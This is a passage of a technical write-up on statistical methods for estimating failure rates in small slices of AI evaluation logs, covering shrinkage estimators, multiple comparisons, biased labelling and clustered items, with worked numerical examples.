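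Random assignment also makes the attributes nearly uncorrelated, which is rarely true of an item log. If a prompt type in the log comes mostly from one user group, as may happen, the effects of prompt type and user group would be harder to separate.

### A comparison on clinical-trial subgroups

Drug trials routinely report a treatment's effect in subgroups defined by age, region or disease severity. Wolbers and colleagues compared two Bayesian ways of shrinking these estimates. The one-way approach fits a separate model for each variable, such as region, with a normal prior on the differences between its levels. The global approach puts all the variables in one model with a horseshoe prior.

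Their main simulation had 1,000 patients, 247 events such as disease progression, and 25 overlapping subgroups defined by 10 variables. In one scenario the drug worked for all patients except a subgroup containing 30% of them. The hazard ratio, the rate of events with the new treatment divided by the rate without it, was 1.00 in that subgroup and about 0.5 to 0.7 in the other patients. The table gives results from 1,000 runs, with the prior scales that Wolbers and colleagues recommend as defaults.

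| | No shrinkage | One-way | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the bad subgroup looked worst | 51% | 65% | 65% |
| Typical estimate in the bad subgroup (true value 1.00) | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 95% interval contains the truth, bad subgroup | 95% | 89% | 81% |
| 95% interval contains the truth, worst-looking subgroup | 81% | 92% | 91% |

Shrinkage made the bad subgroup easier to find but made it look less bad. It helps because it makes the estimates less extreme for small subgroups that stand out by chance. In a second simulation, with 500 patients and 15 subgroups, the unshrunken estimates identified the worst subgroup in 70% of runs, one-way models in 77% to 79%, and global models in 89% to 90%. Most of the global models' lead came from adjusting for other patient characteristics, since one-way models with the same adjustment reached 87% to 89%.

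The choice of prior can greatly change the estimates from a single trial. In GALLIUM, a lymphoma trial, the low-risk subgroup had only 40 events and an unshrunken hazard ratio of 1.17, which suggests harm. With the same data, the one-way estimate was 0.89, 0.78 or 0.72 depending on the prior scale, and the global estimate ranged from 0.75 to 0.68.

The lesson about ranking probably applies to failure logs too. Evaluators should rank slices by shrunken estimates and show the raw failure rates beside them, since the shrunken rate of a truly bad slice is likely to be too low. The accuracy figures won't apply, because each trial subgroup contained at least 15% of the patients, whereas the bad cell in the running example has 1% of the items and about 16 failures. Wolbers and colleagues also examined only subgroups defined by one variable, not combinations, and did not simulate binary outcomes.

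### Does shrinkage replace a correction for multiple comparisons?

An analyst who tests 96 cells at the 5% level should expect about five false alarms. The usual remedy is a stricter threshold. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that a multilevel model makes this unnecessary because it moves the estimates together. If slices have standard error $s$ and their true values have standard deviation $\tau$, the model multiplies the z-score of a difference between two slices by

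$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^2/\tau^2}}$$

When the slices hardly differ, $\tau$ is small and few differences remain significant. Gelman and colleagues simulated eight schools whose true effects had a standard deviation of 5 points and whose estimates had standard errors of 9 to 18. At least one of the 28 pairwise comparisons was significant in 47% of classical analyses and 5% of Bayesian ones. Among the significant differences, 63% of the classical ones and 89% of the Bayesian ones had the right sign.

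This can work because, if the true gaps follow the prior, 90% of the slices given a 90% posterior probability of a real gap do have one. That holds even for slices an analyst picks because they look bad, as long as the model includes all the data that influenced the choice. The trial simulations support the argument, since shrinkage raised coverage for the worst-looking subgroup from 81% to over 90% without any correction.

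But the prior has to roughly match the distribution of the true effects. In the eight-schools simulation, the true effects came from a normal distribution, as the model assumed. In the running example, one cell has a gap of 20 points and 95 have almost none, so the standard deviation of the true gaps is about 2 points. A normal prior with that spread would shrink the 20-point gap to about 4 points, whereas the horseshoe prior shrank it only to 17.

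The spike-and-slab depends in the same way on $\pi$, the prior probability of a real effect. The table applies the earlier formula to three observed gaps. The smallest gap, 10.5 points, is about what we would expect by chance for the highest of 96 ordinary cells.

| Observed gap | $\pi$ = 1/2 | $\pi$ = 1/96 | $\pi$ = 1/480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5 points | 83% | 5% | 1% |
| 15 points | 99% | 51% | 17% |
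| 20 points | Over 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

If each cell is assumed equally likely to be faulty or sound, the unlucky ordinary cell gets an 83% chance of a real fault. A Bayesian analysis with $\pi$ fixed at one half therefore does not correct for the number of cells examined. Learning $\pi$, as PliableBVS does through $\rho$ and $\zeta$, provides that correction, but the model can learn that faults are rare only if the data include the many cells without faults.

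This is why the candidate library has to be complete. If an evaluator looks through 480 slices and includes only the five most striking in the model, most of the effects in the model will look real, and the estimate of $\pi$ will be high. Gelman and colleagues discuss a published claim that attractive parents have more daughters, which rested on one of about 20 possible comparisons. They concede that a classical correction "may not be such a bad idea" there, since true differences in sex ratios are tiny. They also suggest that methods which limit the share of false discoveries suit genetics, where there are a few real effects among many zeros. A search through hundreds of slices is often more like the genetics case than the eight schools example.

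They answer such objections by putting every comparison into the model, which they admit places "more of a burden on the model". *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) still describes the question of multiple Bayesian comparisons as unclear, but repeats the advice to use a hierarchical model. For a fixed grid of 96 cells, an evaluator can follow that advice and check the result by shuffling the failure labels between prompts, keeping each prompt's five outcomes together. Shuffling removes any real link between slices and failures, so anything the model still selects is a false alarm.

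## Failure-rate estimates for small slices in AI evaluations

No published study appears to fit a pliable lasso to the item log of a language-model evaluation. The closest tests on AI systems estimate a failure rate for every slice and leave the selection to the reader. Researchers have used other tools to search language-model failures for bad slices. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), for example, reports results from SliceLine, a program that looks for combinations of properties with high error rates. On LongBench v2, a benchmark of questions about long texts, SliceLine found a combination of three properties with a 93% error rate. The paper presents such slices as candidates, not confirmed findings.

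Failure rates are hard to estimate when slices are small. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) reports results for a content-moderation system on a test set of 790 items. The system wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 safe items with no detectable language (17%) and 4 of the 46 safe English items (9%). The gap is 8 points, but the 95% interval for the rate on items with no detectable language runs from 5% to 45%. The true gap would have to be about 36 to 41 points for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference with this few items.

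### A lasso on slice averages

The structured regression of Herlihy and colleagues starts from the observed rate $Z_a$ in each slice $a$, which has $n_a$ records. It describes each slice by a list of features $\phi_a$ and minimises

$$\sum_a \frac{1}{\sigma_a^2}\big(\theta_0+\theta\cdot\phi_a-Z_a\big)^2+\lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|$$

where $\sigma_a^2$ is the sampling variance of $Z_a$. Their hospital data have four ethnic categories, four age bands and two genders, so there are 10 indicators for single attributes and 32 for combinations. Another 7 features describe the patients in a slice, such as their average number of hospital stays in the previous year. These let slices share information when their patients have similar histories, even if the slices have no attribute in common.

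Ten records are too few to estimate a slice's variance reliably. The method therefore assumes $\sigma_a^2=\sigma^2/n_a$ and estimates a single $\sigma^2$ from all the slices. The shared variance also improves the intervals for the raw averages. Intervals based on each slice's own variance contained the true value much less often than they should have, while those based on the shared variance were accurate.

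Two older estimators also shrink slice rates. The James–Stein estimator, in the version that Herlihy and colleagues test, uses the overall rate $\bar Z$ and the number of slices $G$:

$$\hat\mu_a=\bar Z+\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{(G-3)\,\sigma^2}{\sum_{a'}n_{a'}(Z_{a'}-\bar Z)^2}\Big)(Z_a-\bar Z)$$

The fraction compares the spread that chance alone would produce with the spread in the data. If the two are about equal, every slice gets the overall rate. Each slice keeps the same share of its deviation from $\bar Z$, whether it has 6 records or 600.

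Empirical Bayes estimation lets that share depend on size. It is a simple multilevel model, which estimates the mean $\hat\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$ of the true rates from the data and computes

$$\hat\mu_a=\hat\mu+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n_a}\,(Z_a-\hat\mu)$$

To compare the methods, Herlihy and colleagues trained a simple model on a quarter of the hospital records to predict which patients would return within 30 days. The other 73,988 admissions served as the whole population, so they knew the true rate in every group. They drew 20 evaluation sets of 5,000 records and estimated six measures, including accuracy and the false negative rate.

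All three shrinkage methods were far more accurate than the raw averages, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. They were about equally accurate, though the lasso tended to do best on small groups and empirical Bayes was slightly ahead on large ones. Most of the benefit therefore came from shrinkage, which a one-line formula can provide, rather than from the lasso's ability to set coefficients to zero. The lasso has the practical advantage of established methods for computing intervals.

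Those intervals had close to their nominal coverage and were up to 20% narrower than the intervals for raw averages. Since width falls with the square root of the sample size, a 20% reduction has the same effect as adding about 56% more records. At best, the interval for the six Hispanic women over 80 would be as narrow as a raw-average interval based on about nine.

Herlihy and colleagues do not interpret their lasso coefficients, because the coefficients varied too much in preliminary experiments to support reliable conclusions. This instability is direct evidence against relying on a lasso fit to select slices. Their data set is as large as the one in the running example and has a third as many cells.

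### Tests for a combined effect

To test whether a combination of attributes has its own effect, they instead add the product terms to an ordinary regression and run an F-test on them. They checked this test on the hospital records by generating artificial outcomes with a known cause.

| True cause of the differences between groups | p-value for adding age × ethnicity | Correct at the 5% level? |
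|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.576 | Yes |
| Age and ethnicity, added together | 0.089 | Yes |
| A combination of age and ethnicity | 0.002 | Yes |
| Number of diagnoses | Below 0.001 | No |

In the last case, the outcome depended only on a group's average number of diagnoses, yet the test found a strong interaction between age and ethnicity, possibly because the outcomes used each group's average in the whole population, while the regression used the average in the sample. These averages can differ considerably in a small group, and the product terms can absorb the difference. A similar problem arises in an item log whenever a recorded feature, such as prompt length, is only a rough measure of what makes prompts hard.

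In the speech-recognition data, the evidence for an interaction between race and gender depended on how the recordings were analyzed. The data contain 4,282 recordings from 105 speakers, transcribed by systems from Google, IBM, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple. Error rates were highest for Black men, followed by Black women, white men and white women. When Herlihy and colleagues treated the recordings as independent, the tests supported an interaction, with p-values below 0.001. When they averaged each speaker's recordings first, separate effects of race and gender were enough to explain the differences. They concluded that the data support an additive pattern but don't settle whether there is an interaction.

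### SureMap

Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, replace the lasso penalty with a normal prior that has one scale for each set of attributes. In the running example, the true failure rate for prompt type $j$ and user group $k$ would be

$$\mu_{jk}=\tau_0\,\zeta_0+\tau_T\,\zeta_j+\tau_G\,\zeta_k+\tau_{TG}\,\zeta_{jk}$$

where each $\zeta$ is a draw from a standard normal distribution. A large $\tau_T$ means that prompt types differ a lot in difficulty, and a large $\tau_{TG}$ means that individual cells depart from the additive pattern. With $k$ attributes there are $2^k$ scales to choose.

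SureMap chooses them without cross-validation. It minimises Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which for $G$ slices is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{G}\Big[\sum_a\frac{n_a}{\sigma^2}(\hat\mu_a-Z_a)^2-G+2\sum_a\frac{\partial\hat\mu_a}{\partial Z_a}\Big]$$

The first sum measures how far the estimates move from the raw rates. The last sum estimates the degrees of freedom, so the formula penalizes estimators that follow the data closely. If the slice rates are normally distributed with known variances, the formula's expected value equals the true squared error, weighted by slice size. This weighting gives small slices little influence on how much the method shrinks the estimates.

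SureMap gives the same estimates as a weighted ridge regression on the indicators for attributes and combinations. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the coefficients, so in the simplest case it shrinks them all by the same proportion. This works well when there are many small effects, but the lasso is better suited to a few large ones. Like other methods with normal priors, SureMap never sets a coefficient to exactly zero, so it doesn't select slices.

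Khodak and colleagues tested SureMap on the hospital data, on Llama 3 70B predicting incomes from census records, and on OpenAI's Whisper transcribing speech. It was significantly more accurate than the lasso version and the other methods on the first two, with the largest gains in small groups. On speech it was about as accurate as a James–Stein estimator. These results don't isolate the effect of using ridge instead of lasso, because SureMap also tunes a separate scale for each set of attributes, while the lasso version uses a single $\lambda$ for all of them.

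A further experiment used census data from 50 states and territories, broken down by race, sex and age. Most of the improvement came from shrinking estimates towards the overall mean and from the effects of single attributes. Adding effects for pairs of attributes made the single-state estimates slightly worse. The differences in these data seem to be mostly additive, so they are a weak test of how well SureMap would estimate a fault confined to one combination of attributes.

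SureMap can also combine data from several customers who use the same model. Compared with raw averages, this roughly halved the error for a typical state and improved the estimates for 48 of the 50. It could also help with isolated faults, because if the same cell fails in every deployment, the prior mean for that cell rises and shrinkage no longer pulls its estimate towards those of ordinary cells.

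### Prediction-powered smoothing

The most recent work, by Kawano and colleagues in September 2026, addresses evaluations in which most items have no label because grading is expensive. It builds on the Fay–Herriot model, which dates from 1979 and was first used to estimate incomes in small places. If $z_a$ is the estimate from a slice's own labels and $d_a$ its sampling variance, the model is

$$z_a\sim\text{Normal}(\theta_a,\,d_a),\qquad\theta_a=x_a\cdot\beta+v_a,\qquad v_a\sim\text{Normal}(0,\sigma_v^2)$$

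and the resulting estimate is

$$\gamma_a z_a+(1-\gamma_a)\,x_a\cdot\beta,\qquad\gamma_a=\frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2+d_a}$$

This is the empirical Bayes formula with a regression in place of the common mean. It moves the estimate for a slice with few labels towards the rate that the regression predicts for similar slices.

The predictions come from information that is easy to get for every item, such as a language model's grade or the share of earlier models that answered a question correctly. Prediction-powered inference averages these predictions over all the items in a slice, then adds the average of outcome minus prediction over the labelled items. This removes any systematic error in the predictions but can add noise. If predictions and outcomes have equal variance and correlation $r$, the variance of their difference is $2(1-r)$ times that of the outcomes, so the method reduces variance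 only when $r$ exceeds 0.5. A tuned version multiplies the predictions by a fitted slope, which falls towards zero when they are poor.

Kawano and colleagues use the tuned estimate as the input to the Fay–Herriot model and call the result prediction-powered smoothing. An extension adds an effect for each level of a taxonomy, much as hierNest does for regression coefficients. They tested the methods on the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 on 34 task types from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Each of 100 random samples contained 932 of the 9,324 questions, or about 27 per task type. The table gives the root mean squared error in percentage points.

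| Method | Weak predictions ($r$ = 0.31) | Strong predictions ($r$ = 0.61) |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled items only | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Fay–Herriot with a common mean, no predictions | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10.6 | 7.4 |
| Tuned version | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| Prediction-powered smoothing | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| With taxonomy | 7.2 | 5.9 |

Shrinkage towards a common mean barely improved the estimates on its own, probably because the task types differ so much in difficulty that each kept most of its own estimate. Nearly all of the improvement came from the predictions and the taxonomy. As expected from the formula, untuned prediction-powered inference made the weak case worse. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) found a similar loss when estimating how a small model's accuracy changes with a continuous variable. With 50 labels, a local version of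 prediction-powered inference had 1.6 times the mean squared error of the plain estimate, while a method called LACE reduced that error by a factor of 4.7.

Kawano and colleagues' second test used PRISM, a collection of 68,371 chatbot responses that users rated from 1 to 100. The slices were 63 combinations of chatbot and conversation type. A language model predicted each rating, for about six dollars in total. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.40 with individual ratings but 0.93 with slice averages, which made them useful for smoothing. With 10% of the ratings, the raw averages had a root mean squared error of 2.5 points. Smoothing with the predictions and features such as response length reduced it to 1.5.

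In one such sample, smoothing narrowed the intervals from 15 points to 7 in the quarter of slices with the least precise raw averages. These slices also had the lowest satisfaction. The extra precision is useful if the regression describes these slices well, but the estimates for the least satisfied users depend most on that assumption.

A slice with no failures has an estimated variance $d_a$ of zero, so $\gamma_a$ is 1 and the model would estimate its failure rate as exactly 0%, with no shrinkage. Kawano and colleagues leave such slices out of their results, which excluded fewer than one task type per sample on average. But at a failure rate of 10%, 35% of slices with ten independent items would have no failures. The shared variance that Herlihy and colleagues use avoids this problem.

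### Biased samples of labelled items

All these methods assume that the labelled items are a random sample, or at least that the evaluator knows each item's chance of being sampled. In a deployed product, however, graders often see conversations that users complained about or that a filter flagged.

Kawano and colleagues show the effect on PRISM. Users' ratings averaged 81.7 for the responses they chose to continue with and 54.1 for the others. The experiment sampled chosen responses at about half the rate of the others and then analysed the sample as if it were random. Estimated satisfaction was too low however many labels the sample contained. More labels narrowed the 95% intervals around the wrong value, so their coverage fell well below 95%. Prediction-powered inference does not fix this, because it measures the prediction errors on the same biased sample. The language model's scores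 could not have revealed the problem either, because they differed by only about 5 points between chosen and rejected responses.

Suppose that, in the running example, each failure is twice as likely to reach a grader as each success. A cell with a true failure rate of 10% would then have an observed rate of $0.2/(0.2+0.9)$, or 18%. With 52 labels, the interval is about 8% to 29%, which still contains the true rate. With 1,000 labels, it narrows to 16% to 21% and no longer contains the true rate.

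This bias adds 0.69 to the log-odds of failure. If it is the same in every cell, a logistic regression absorbs it in the intercept $\beta_0$, and the modifying effects stay correct even though the failure rates are wrong. But if only user group 3 reports failures more often, and only on prompt type 7, then $\theta_{7,3}$ rises by 0.69 without any fault in the system. Evaluators can address this by drawing at least some items at random for grading. If they sample suspicious items more heavily, they can correct for it by weighting each label by the inverse of its sampling probability.

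### One cell under normal shrinkage

As noted earlier, a normal prior would shrink the bad cell's 20-point gap to about 4 points. To see why, assume that the cell's observed rate equals its true rate of 30%. Across the 96 cells, the true rates have a variance of 4.2 squared percentage points. With an outcome variance of 0.09, the sampling variance of a cell is $0.09/52=0.00173$, or 17.3 squared points. The Fay–Herriot model with a common mean then gives

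$$\gamma=\frac{4.2}{4.2+17.3}=0.20,\qquad 0.20\times30\%+0.80\times10\%=14\%$$

The James–Stein estimator and SureMap also give about 14%. SureMap's attribute terms don't improve its estimate here. When one cell of a balanced table is faulty, the averages for its user group and prompt type rise by no more than the cell-level term already accounts for, so the expected error is lowest when the scales $\tau_T$ and $\tau_G$ are both zero.

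Using each cell's own variance lowers the estimate further. The outcome variance at a 30% failure rate is 0.21, which raises $d$ to 40 squared points and reduces the estimate to 12%. It also makes shrinkage uneven in ordinary cells. A cell with 2 failures in 52 items has a low estimated variance and keeps 37% of its deviation from the mean, while a cell equally far above the mean keeps only 14%. Deviations below the mean are therefore shrunk less than deviations above it, whether they come from chance or from real differences.

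A domain-level prediction could keep the estimate for the bad cell from being shrunk too low. If an automatic grader also found a failure rate near 30% there, the regression would predict a high rate and the shrinkage would do little harm. But if the grader misses the same failures, which is plausible when it is a language model similar to the one being evaluated, the smoothed estimate will be too low.

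### Why a lower average error can hide the failing slice

Most of these studies evaluate an estimator by its error averaged over slices. The table does the same for the running example, with errors in percentage points.

| Estimate | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error | Typical estimate for the bad cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rate of each cell | 3.3 | 4.2 | 30% |
| Normal shrinkage | 0.8 | 1.8 | 14% |
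| 10% for every cell | 0.4 | 2.1 | 10% |

The table that gives every cell the same rate has the lowest mean absolute error, the measure that Herlihy et al. and Khodak et al. both report. Normal shrinkage more than halves the root mean squared error because improvements in the other 95 cells outweigh the larger error in the bad cell, where the typical error rises from about 6 points to 16.

Average coverage can be just as misleading. After normal shrinkage, the 95% interval for the bad cell runs from about 10% to 18% and almost never contains the true rate of 30%. The intervals for the other cells nearly always contain their true rates, so average coverage is 99%. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, Kawano and colleagues report coverage of 93% to 95%, averaged over 34 task types. If the interval for one task type always missed the true rate, that average would fall by less than 3 points.

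Validation can also miss a large error in a single slice. Kawano and colleagues developed a cross-validation score that corrects for noise in the held-out labels. On PRISM, its estimate of the chosen estimator's error was within 7% of the true error on average, while ordinary cross-validation overstated the error fourfold. But the score is a single average over slices. In the running example, it would rank normal shrinkage above the raw rates, even though the bad cell accounts for most of the squared error that remains after shrinkage.

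Shrinkage leaves the bad cell at the top of the ranking when cells are equal in size, but may not when their sizes differ. Under the same prior, a slice with 3 failures in 10 items gets an estimate of 10.9%, and a slice with 120 failures in 1,000 items gets 11.6%. The evidence of a fault is stronger for the second slice, though the first may have the more serious fault. Khodak and colleagues warn that shrinkage biases results towards smaller disparities and could make a system look fairer than it is.

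*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) suggests two ways to make such errors more visible. One is to report the probability that a user completes a given number of future tasks without a failure. For ten independent tasks, this is 35% at the overall failure rate, 22% at the shrunken rate of 14%, and 3% at the bad cell's true rate. The other is to repeat the analysis with a range of priors. Raising the prior standard deviation of the cell rates from 1 to 10 percentage points raises the estimate for the bad cell from 11% to 27%, so the estimate depends largely on the prior.

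An evaluator can also report the worst slice. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes averages over items, averages over groups and worst-group results, and notes that only worst-group results expose concentrated failures. In the running example, both averages are 10%. The highest raw rate would usually be near 30%, but chance alone would bring it to around 20%. The shrunken estimate corrects for chance, but it also removes most of the increase caused by a real fault. Listing the number of items beside the raw and shrunken rates lets readers see which slices need more labels.

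## Correlated evaluation items

The five responses to a prompt tend to fail together, so the standard error of 4.2 points for a cell in the running example is too small. A cell contains only about ten prompts, so an analysis that treats the responses as independent can mistake two or three hard prompts for a fault in the slice.

### Where the correlation comes from

Repeated responses are the most obvious source of correlation. Miller also lists reading benchmarks that ask several questions about one passage, such as DROP and RACE, and MGSM, which translates the same maths problems into several languages. In logs from a deployed product, one user's prompts share a topic and a writing style. Prompts built from the same template are also correlated, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes that prompt sets usually come from a modest number of templates and families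 of paraphrases. It also cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. For one of those four prompts, only about half of the sampled responses were harmful, so the share of harmful responses can't be calculated from the share of prompts that produced them.

*KinyaMed* (2026) describes an extreme case, an evaluation set with 17,942 rows built from nine sentences. Resampling the rows shows how much the score would change with other variations on the same nine sentences, but an evaluator deciding whether to deploy a system needs to know how much it would change with nine different sentences.

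Clusters can also be nested, such as responses within prompts within templates. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the responses to them as one cluster. The right level for clustering depends on what the items represent. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites work by Abadie and colleagues showing that the need for clustering depends on how researchers sampled the data, not only on whether outcomes are correlated. If the 1,000 prompts are the only ones that matter, the only uncertainty is in the responses, but if they represent prompts that future users will write, each prompt is a cluster.

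### The design effect

Suppose each cluster has $m$ items, each outcome has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two outcomes in a cluster have correlation $\rho$. The sum of a cluster's outcomes then has variance $m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2$. With independent items it would be $m\sigma^2$, and the ratio of the two is the design effect:

$$\text{DEFF} = 1+(m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\text{DEFF}}$$

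The effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent items that would give the same precision.

Suppose the correlation between responses to the same prompt is 0.5 in the running example. At a 10% failure rate, if one response fails, another to the same prompt fails 55% of the time. The design effect is $1+4\times0.5=3$, so the 52 items in a cell carry about as much information as 17 independent items, and the standard error rises from 4.2 to 7.2 points. The bad cell's gap falls from nearly five standard errors to 2.8. With the spike-and-slab prior used earlier and one expected fault in 96 cells, the probability that a 20-point gap is real drops from 99% to 9%.

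Collecting more responses per prompt adds little information. The 5,000 responses are equivalent to 1,667 independent items, and even 100 responses to each prompt would be equivalent to fewer than 2,000. One response to each of 5,000 different prompts would give 5,000 independent items. In Miller's example, question difficulty is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which implies a correlation of 1/3. Unlimited repeats would then reduce the variance by at most two thirds, compared with asking each question once.

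### Miller's clustered standard error

The design effect requires a value for $\rho$ and assumes clusters of equal size. Miller recommends a formula from the social sciences that needs neither:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\sqrt{\text{SE}^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{g}\sum_{i\in g}\sum_{\substack{j\in g\\ j\neq i}}(y_i-\bar y)(y_j-\bar y)}$$

Here $g$ runs over the clusters and SE is the ordinary standard error. The added term sums the products of the deviations over all ordered pairs of different items in the same cluster. If all five responses to a prompt fail when the average failure rate is 10%, each deviation is 0.9. The prompt then contributes $5\times0.81=4.05$ to the sum in the ordinary formula, and its 20 ordered pairs add another $20\times0.81=16.2$.

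Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The last two columns of the table follow from the ratios if the clusters in each benchmark are equal in size.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered SE ÷ ordinary SE | Implied correlation | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.54 | 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.09 | 2,890 |
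| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.28 | 710 |

RACE-H has about a third as many questions as DROP but gives almost three times as much information.

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, found average ratios of 1.4 to 2.1 in simulations with 250 clusters. The design effect uses the correlation between the 0/1 outcomes, which is easy to confuse with the clusters' share of the variance on the log-odds scale. When that share was half, the ratio was 1.6, which implies a correlation of only about 0.14 between the outcomes.

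### Slices that cut across clusters

Correlation reduces precision when a slice is made up of whole clusters. All five responses to a prompt come from the same user group, so comparing two groups means comparing different prompts, some of which are harder than others. If the property that defines the slice varies within each cluster, much of the difference in difficulty cancels out. For example, if an evaluator sends 500 questions in both a formal and an informal wording, a hard question tends to be hard in both, so the difference between the two outcomes depends less on the question's difficulty.

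The table gives the standard error of a gap between two halves of a 1,000-item evaluation, at a 10% failure rate and a correlation of 0.5.

| Design | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|
| 500 questions, each in both wordings | 1.3 points |
| 1,000 separate questions | 1.9 points |
| 500 questions with two responses each, property constant within a question | 2.3 points |

One formula covers all three rows. For clusters of equal size, the variance of a gap changes by the factor

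$$1+(m-1)\,\rho_x\,\rho$$

where $\rho_x$ is the correlation of the slice's own 0/1 column within clusters. It is 1 if the property is constant in every cluster, which gives the usual design effect. If the property splits every cluster evenly, $\rho_x=-1/(m-1)$ and the factor is $1-\rho$.

Miller uses the same cancellation to compare two language models on the same questions. (Miller's worked example, with a correlation of 0.5, reports that pairing reduces the variance by a third, but the formula gives a half.) The analysis must include the level at which the items match, which here is the individual question. Mandujano Reyes compared six models on 1,497 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. When the analysis adjusted only for the 14 subjects, the standard error of a difference between two models was 1.57 points. Adding a term for each question reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from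 a paired test.

Modifying effects can benefit too. An evaluator testing whether informal wording does more harm in user group 3 than elsewhere compares within-question differences across user groups, so the questions' difficulty still cancels. The gain is smaller if the effect of wording varies from question to question. But $\theta_{7,3}$ in the running example does not benefit, because the prompt type and the user group are both constant within a prompt.

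The same is true of race and gender in the speech-recognition data of Herlihy and colleagues, which has 4,282 recordings from 105 speakers, or about 41 per speaker. If two recordings of one speaker had a correlation of 0.1 (an assumed value), the design effect would be 5.0 and the effective size about 860. Standard errors would be 2.2 times as large as in an analysis that treats the recordings as independent, and a p-value of 0.001 would become 0.14. Even a small correlation could explain why the evidence for an interaction disappeared when Herlihy and colleagues averaged each speaker's recordings. The effective size is even smaller when some speakers have more recordings than others. It would be about 470 if the number of recordings per speaker had a standard deviation equal to its mean. The hospital data of Herlihy and colleagues has only 1.3 admissions per patient on average, so its design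 effect would be small even with a high correlation.

### A penalty for clustered noise

Correlation between items in the same cluster increases the covariance that arises by chance between the outcome and the column for any slice made of whole clusters. A penalty set for independent items is then too small, so the model selects too many slices.

Belloni, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2014), in *Inference in High Dimensional Panel Models with an Application to Gun Control*, correct for this by giving each column its own penalty weight, $\phi_j$. With squared-error loss divided by $2N$, the penalty is $\lambda\sum_j\phi_j|\beta_j|$, where

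$$\lambda=\frac{c}{\sqrt N}\,\Phi^{-1}\!\Big(1-\frac{\gamma}{2p}\Big),\qquad \phi_j^2=\frac1N\sum_g\Big(\sum_{i\in g}x_{ij}e_i\Big)^2$$

Here $p$ is the number of columns, $\gamma$ is roughly the accepted chance that any irrelevant column enters, $\Phi^{-1}$ is the normal quantile function, and $c$ is a constant above 1. The noise $e_i$ is unknown, so the method estimates it from the residuals of a preliminary fit and then updates the weights. The inner sum adds up the noise within a cluster before squaring, as Miller's formula does. For independent items, the weight would use the sum of the separate squares.

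With 96 cells, $\gamma=0.05$ and $c$ close to 1, a cell's gap must exceed about 3.5 standard errors to enter the model. If the items were independent, this threshold would be 14 points, and the bad cell would normally enter. With the design effect of 3, the threshold should be 25 points, which usually keeps the bad cell out. An evaluator who uses the 14-point threshold anyway admits any cell whose gap exceeds two true standard errors, so about four ordinary cells will enter along with the bad one.

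Raising $\lambda$ for every column would penalize slices that cut across clusters too heavily. These slices have less chance covariance than they would with independent items, so they should have a lighter penalty. The separate weights $\phi_j$ allow heavier penalties for some columns and lighter ones for others.

Belloni and colleagues also prove a bound on the estimation error. It has the same form as the bound for independent data, but with an effective number of observations in place of $N$. In the running example, this effective number is again about 1,667.

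The simulations had 50 to 200 clusters of ten observations each, with a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring errors. Penalty weights meant for independent data let a few irrelevant variables into the model. This biased the estimates of the main effect of interest, and tests rejected true null hypotheses too often. Using clustered standard errors after the selection did not fix this, because the selection favours irrelevant variables that happen to match the noise. Penalty weights that account for clustering did better than every other tested method an analyst could use in practice.

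Their method first subtracts the cluster average from every variable. This removes stable differences between clusters, but it also turns every property that is constant within a cluster into a column of zeros, so the step does not suit most slice searches. An evaluator who wants to study user groups or prompt types has to skip it and keep only the weights.

### Cross-validation that splits clusters

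Cross-validation can also choose too small a $\lambda$ if the folds split up the responses to a prompt, even if the model contains no information about individual prompts. The chance error in an ordinary cell's failure rate has a standard deviation of 7.2 points, which combines the error from the choice of prompts (6.6 points) and the variation between responses to the same prompt (2.9 points). With random folds, the same prompts appear in the training and test data, so fitting the error from the choice of prompts improves predictions on the test data, just as fitting a real difference between cells would. Keeping all the responses to a prompt in one fold, as recommended earlier, removes this improvement.

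Tibshirani and Friedman had a similar problem with their data on crime in American states, which has one row per state and year from 1977 to 2014. They trained on one half of the period and tested on the other. Ordinary cross-validation, which ignored the order of the years, chose a poor model size for the lasso. This is only one dataset, and the change in period may have contributed. Keeping each state in a single fold would not have tested predictions for a different period. For a log that covers several months, folds of consecutive weeks may work better if the evaluator wants to predict future failures.

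A large dataset can contain few clusters. Tibshirani and Friedman's skin-cancer training set has 17,053 image pixels from 16 patients, and most patients have only normal pixels or only cancerous ones. They tested the model on 7,963 pixels from nine other patients, which avoids the leak. The area under the curve was about 97% for the pliable lasso and 94% for the ordinary lasso, an improvement they call significant. But with nine patients, even a correlation of 0.1 between pixels from the same patient would make the test set equivalent to about 90 independent pixels, so the improvement may not hold for other patients.

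Herlihy and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by cross-validation with ten folds that balanced the demographic groups but did not group recordings by speaker. In their recording-level analysis, the same speaker could therefore appear in both the training and test folds.

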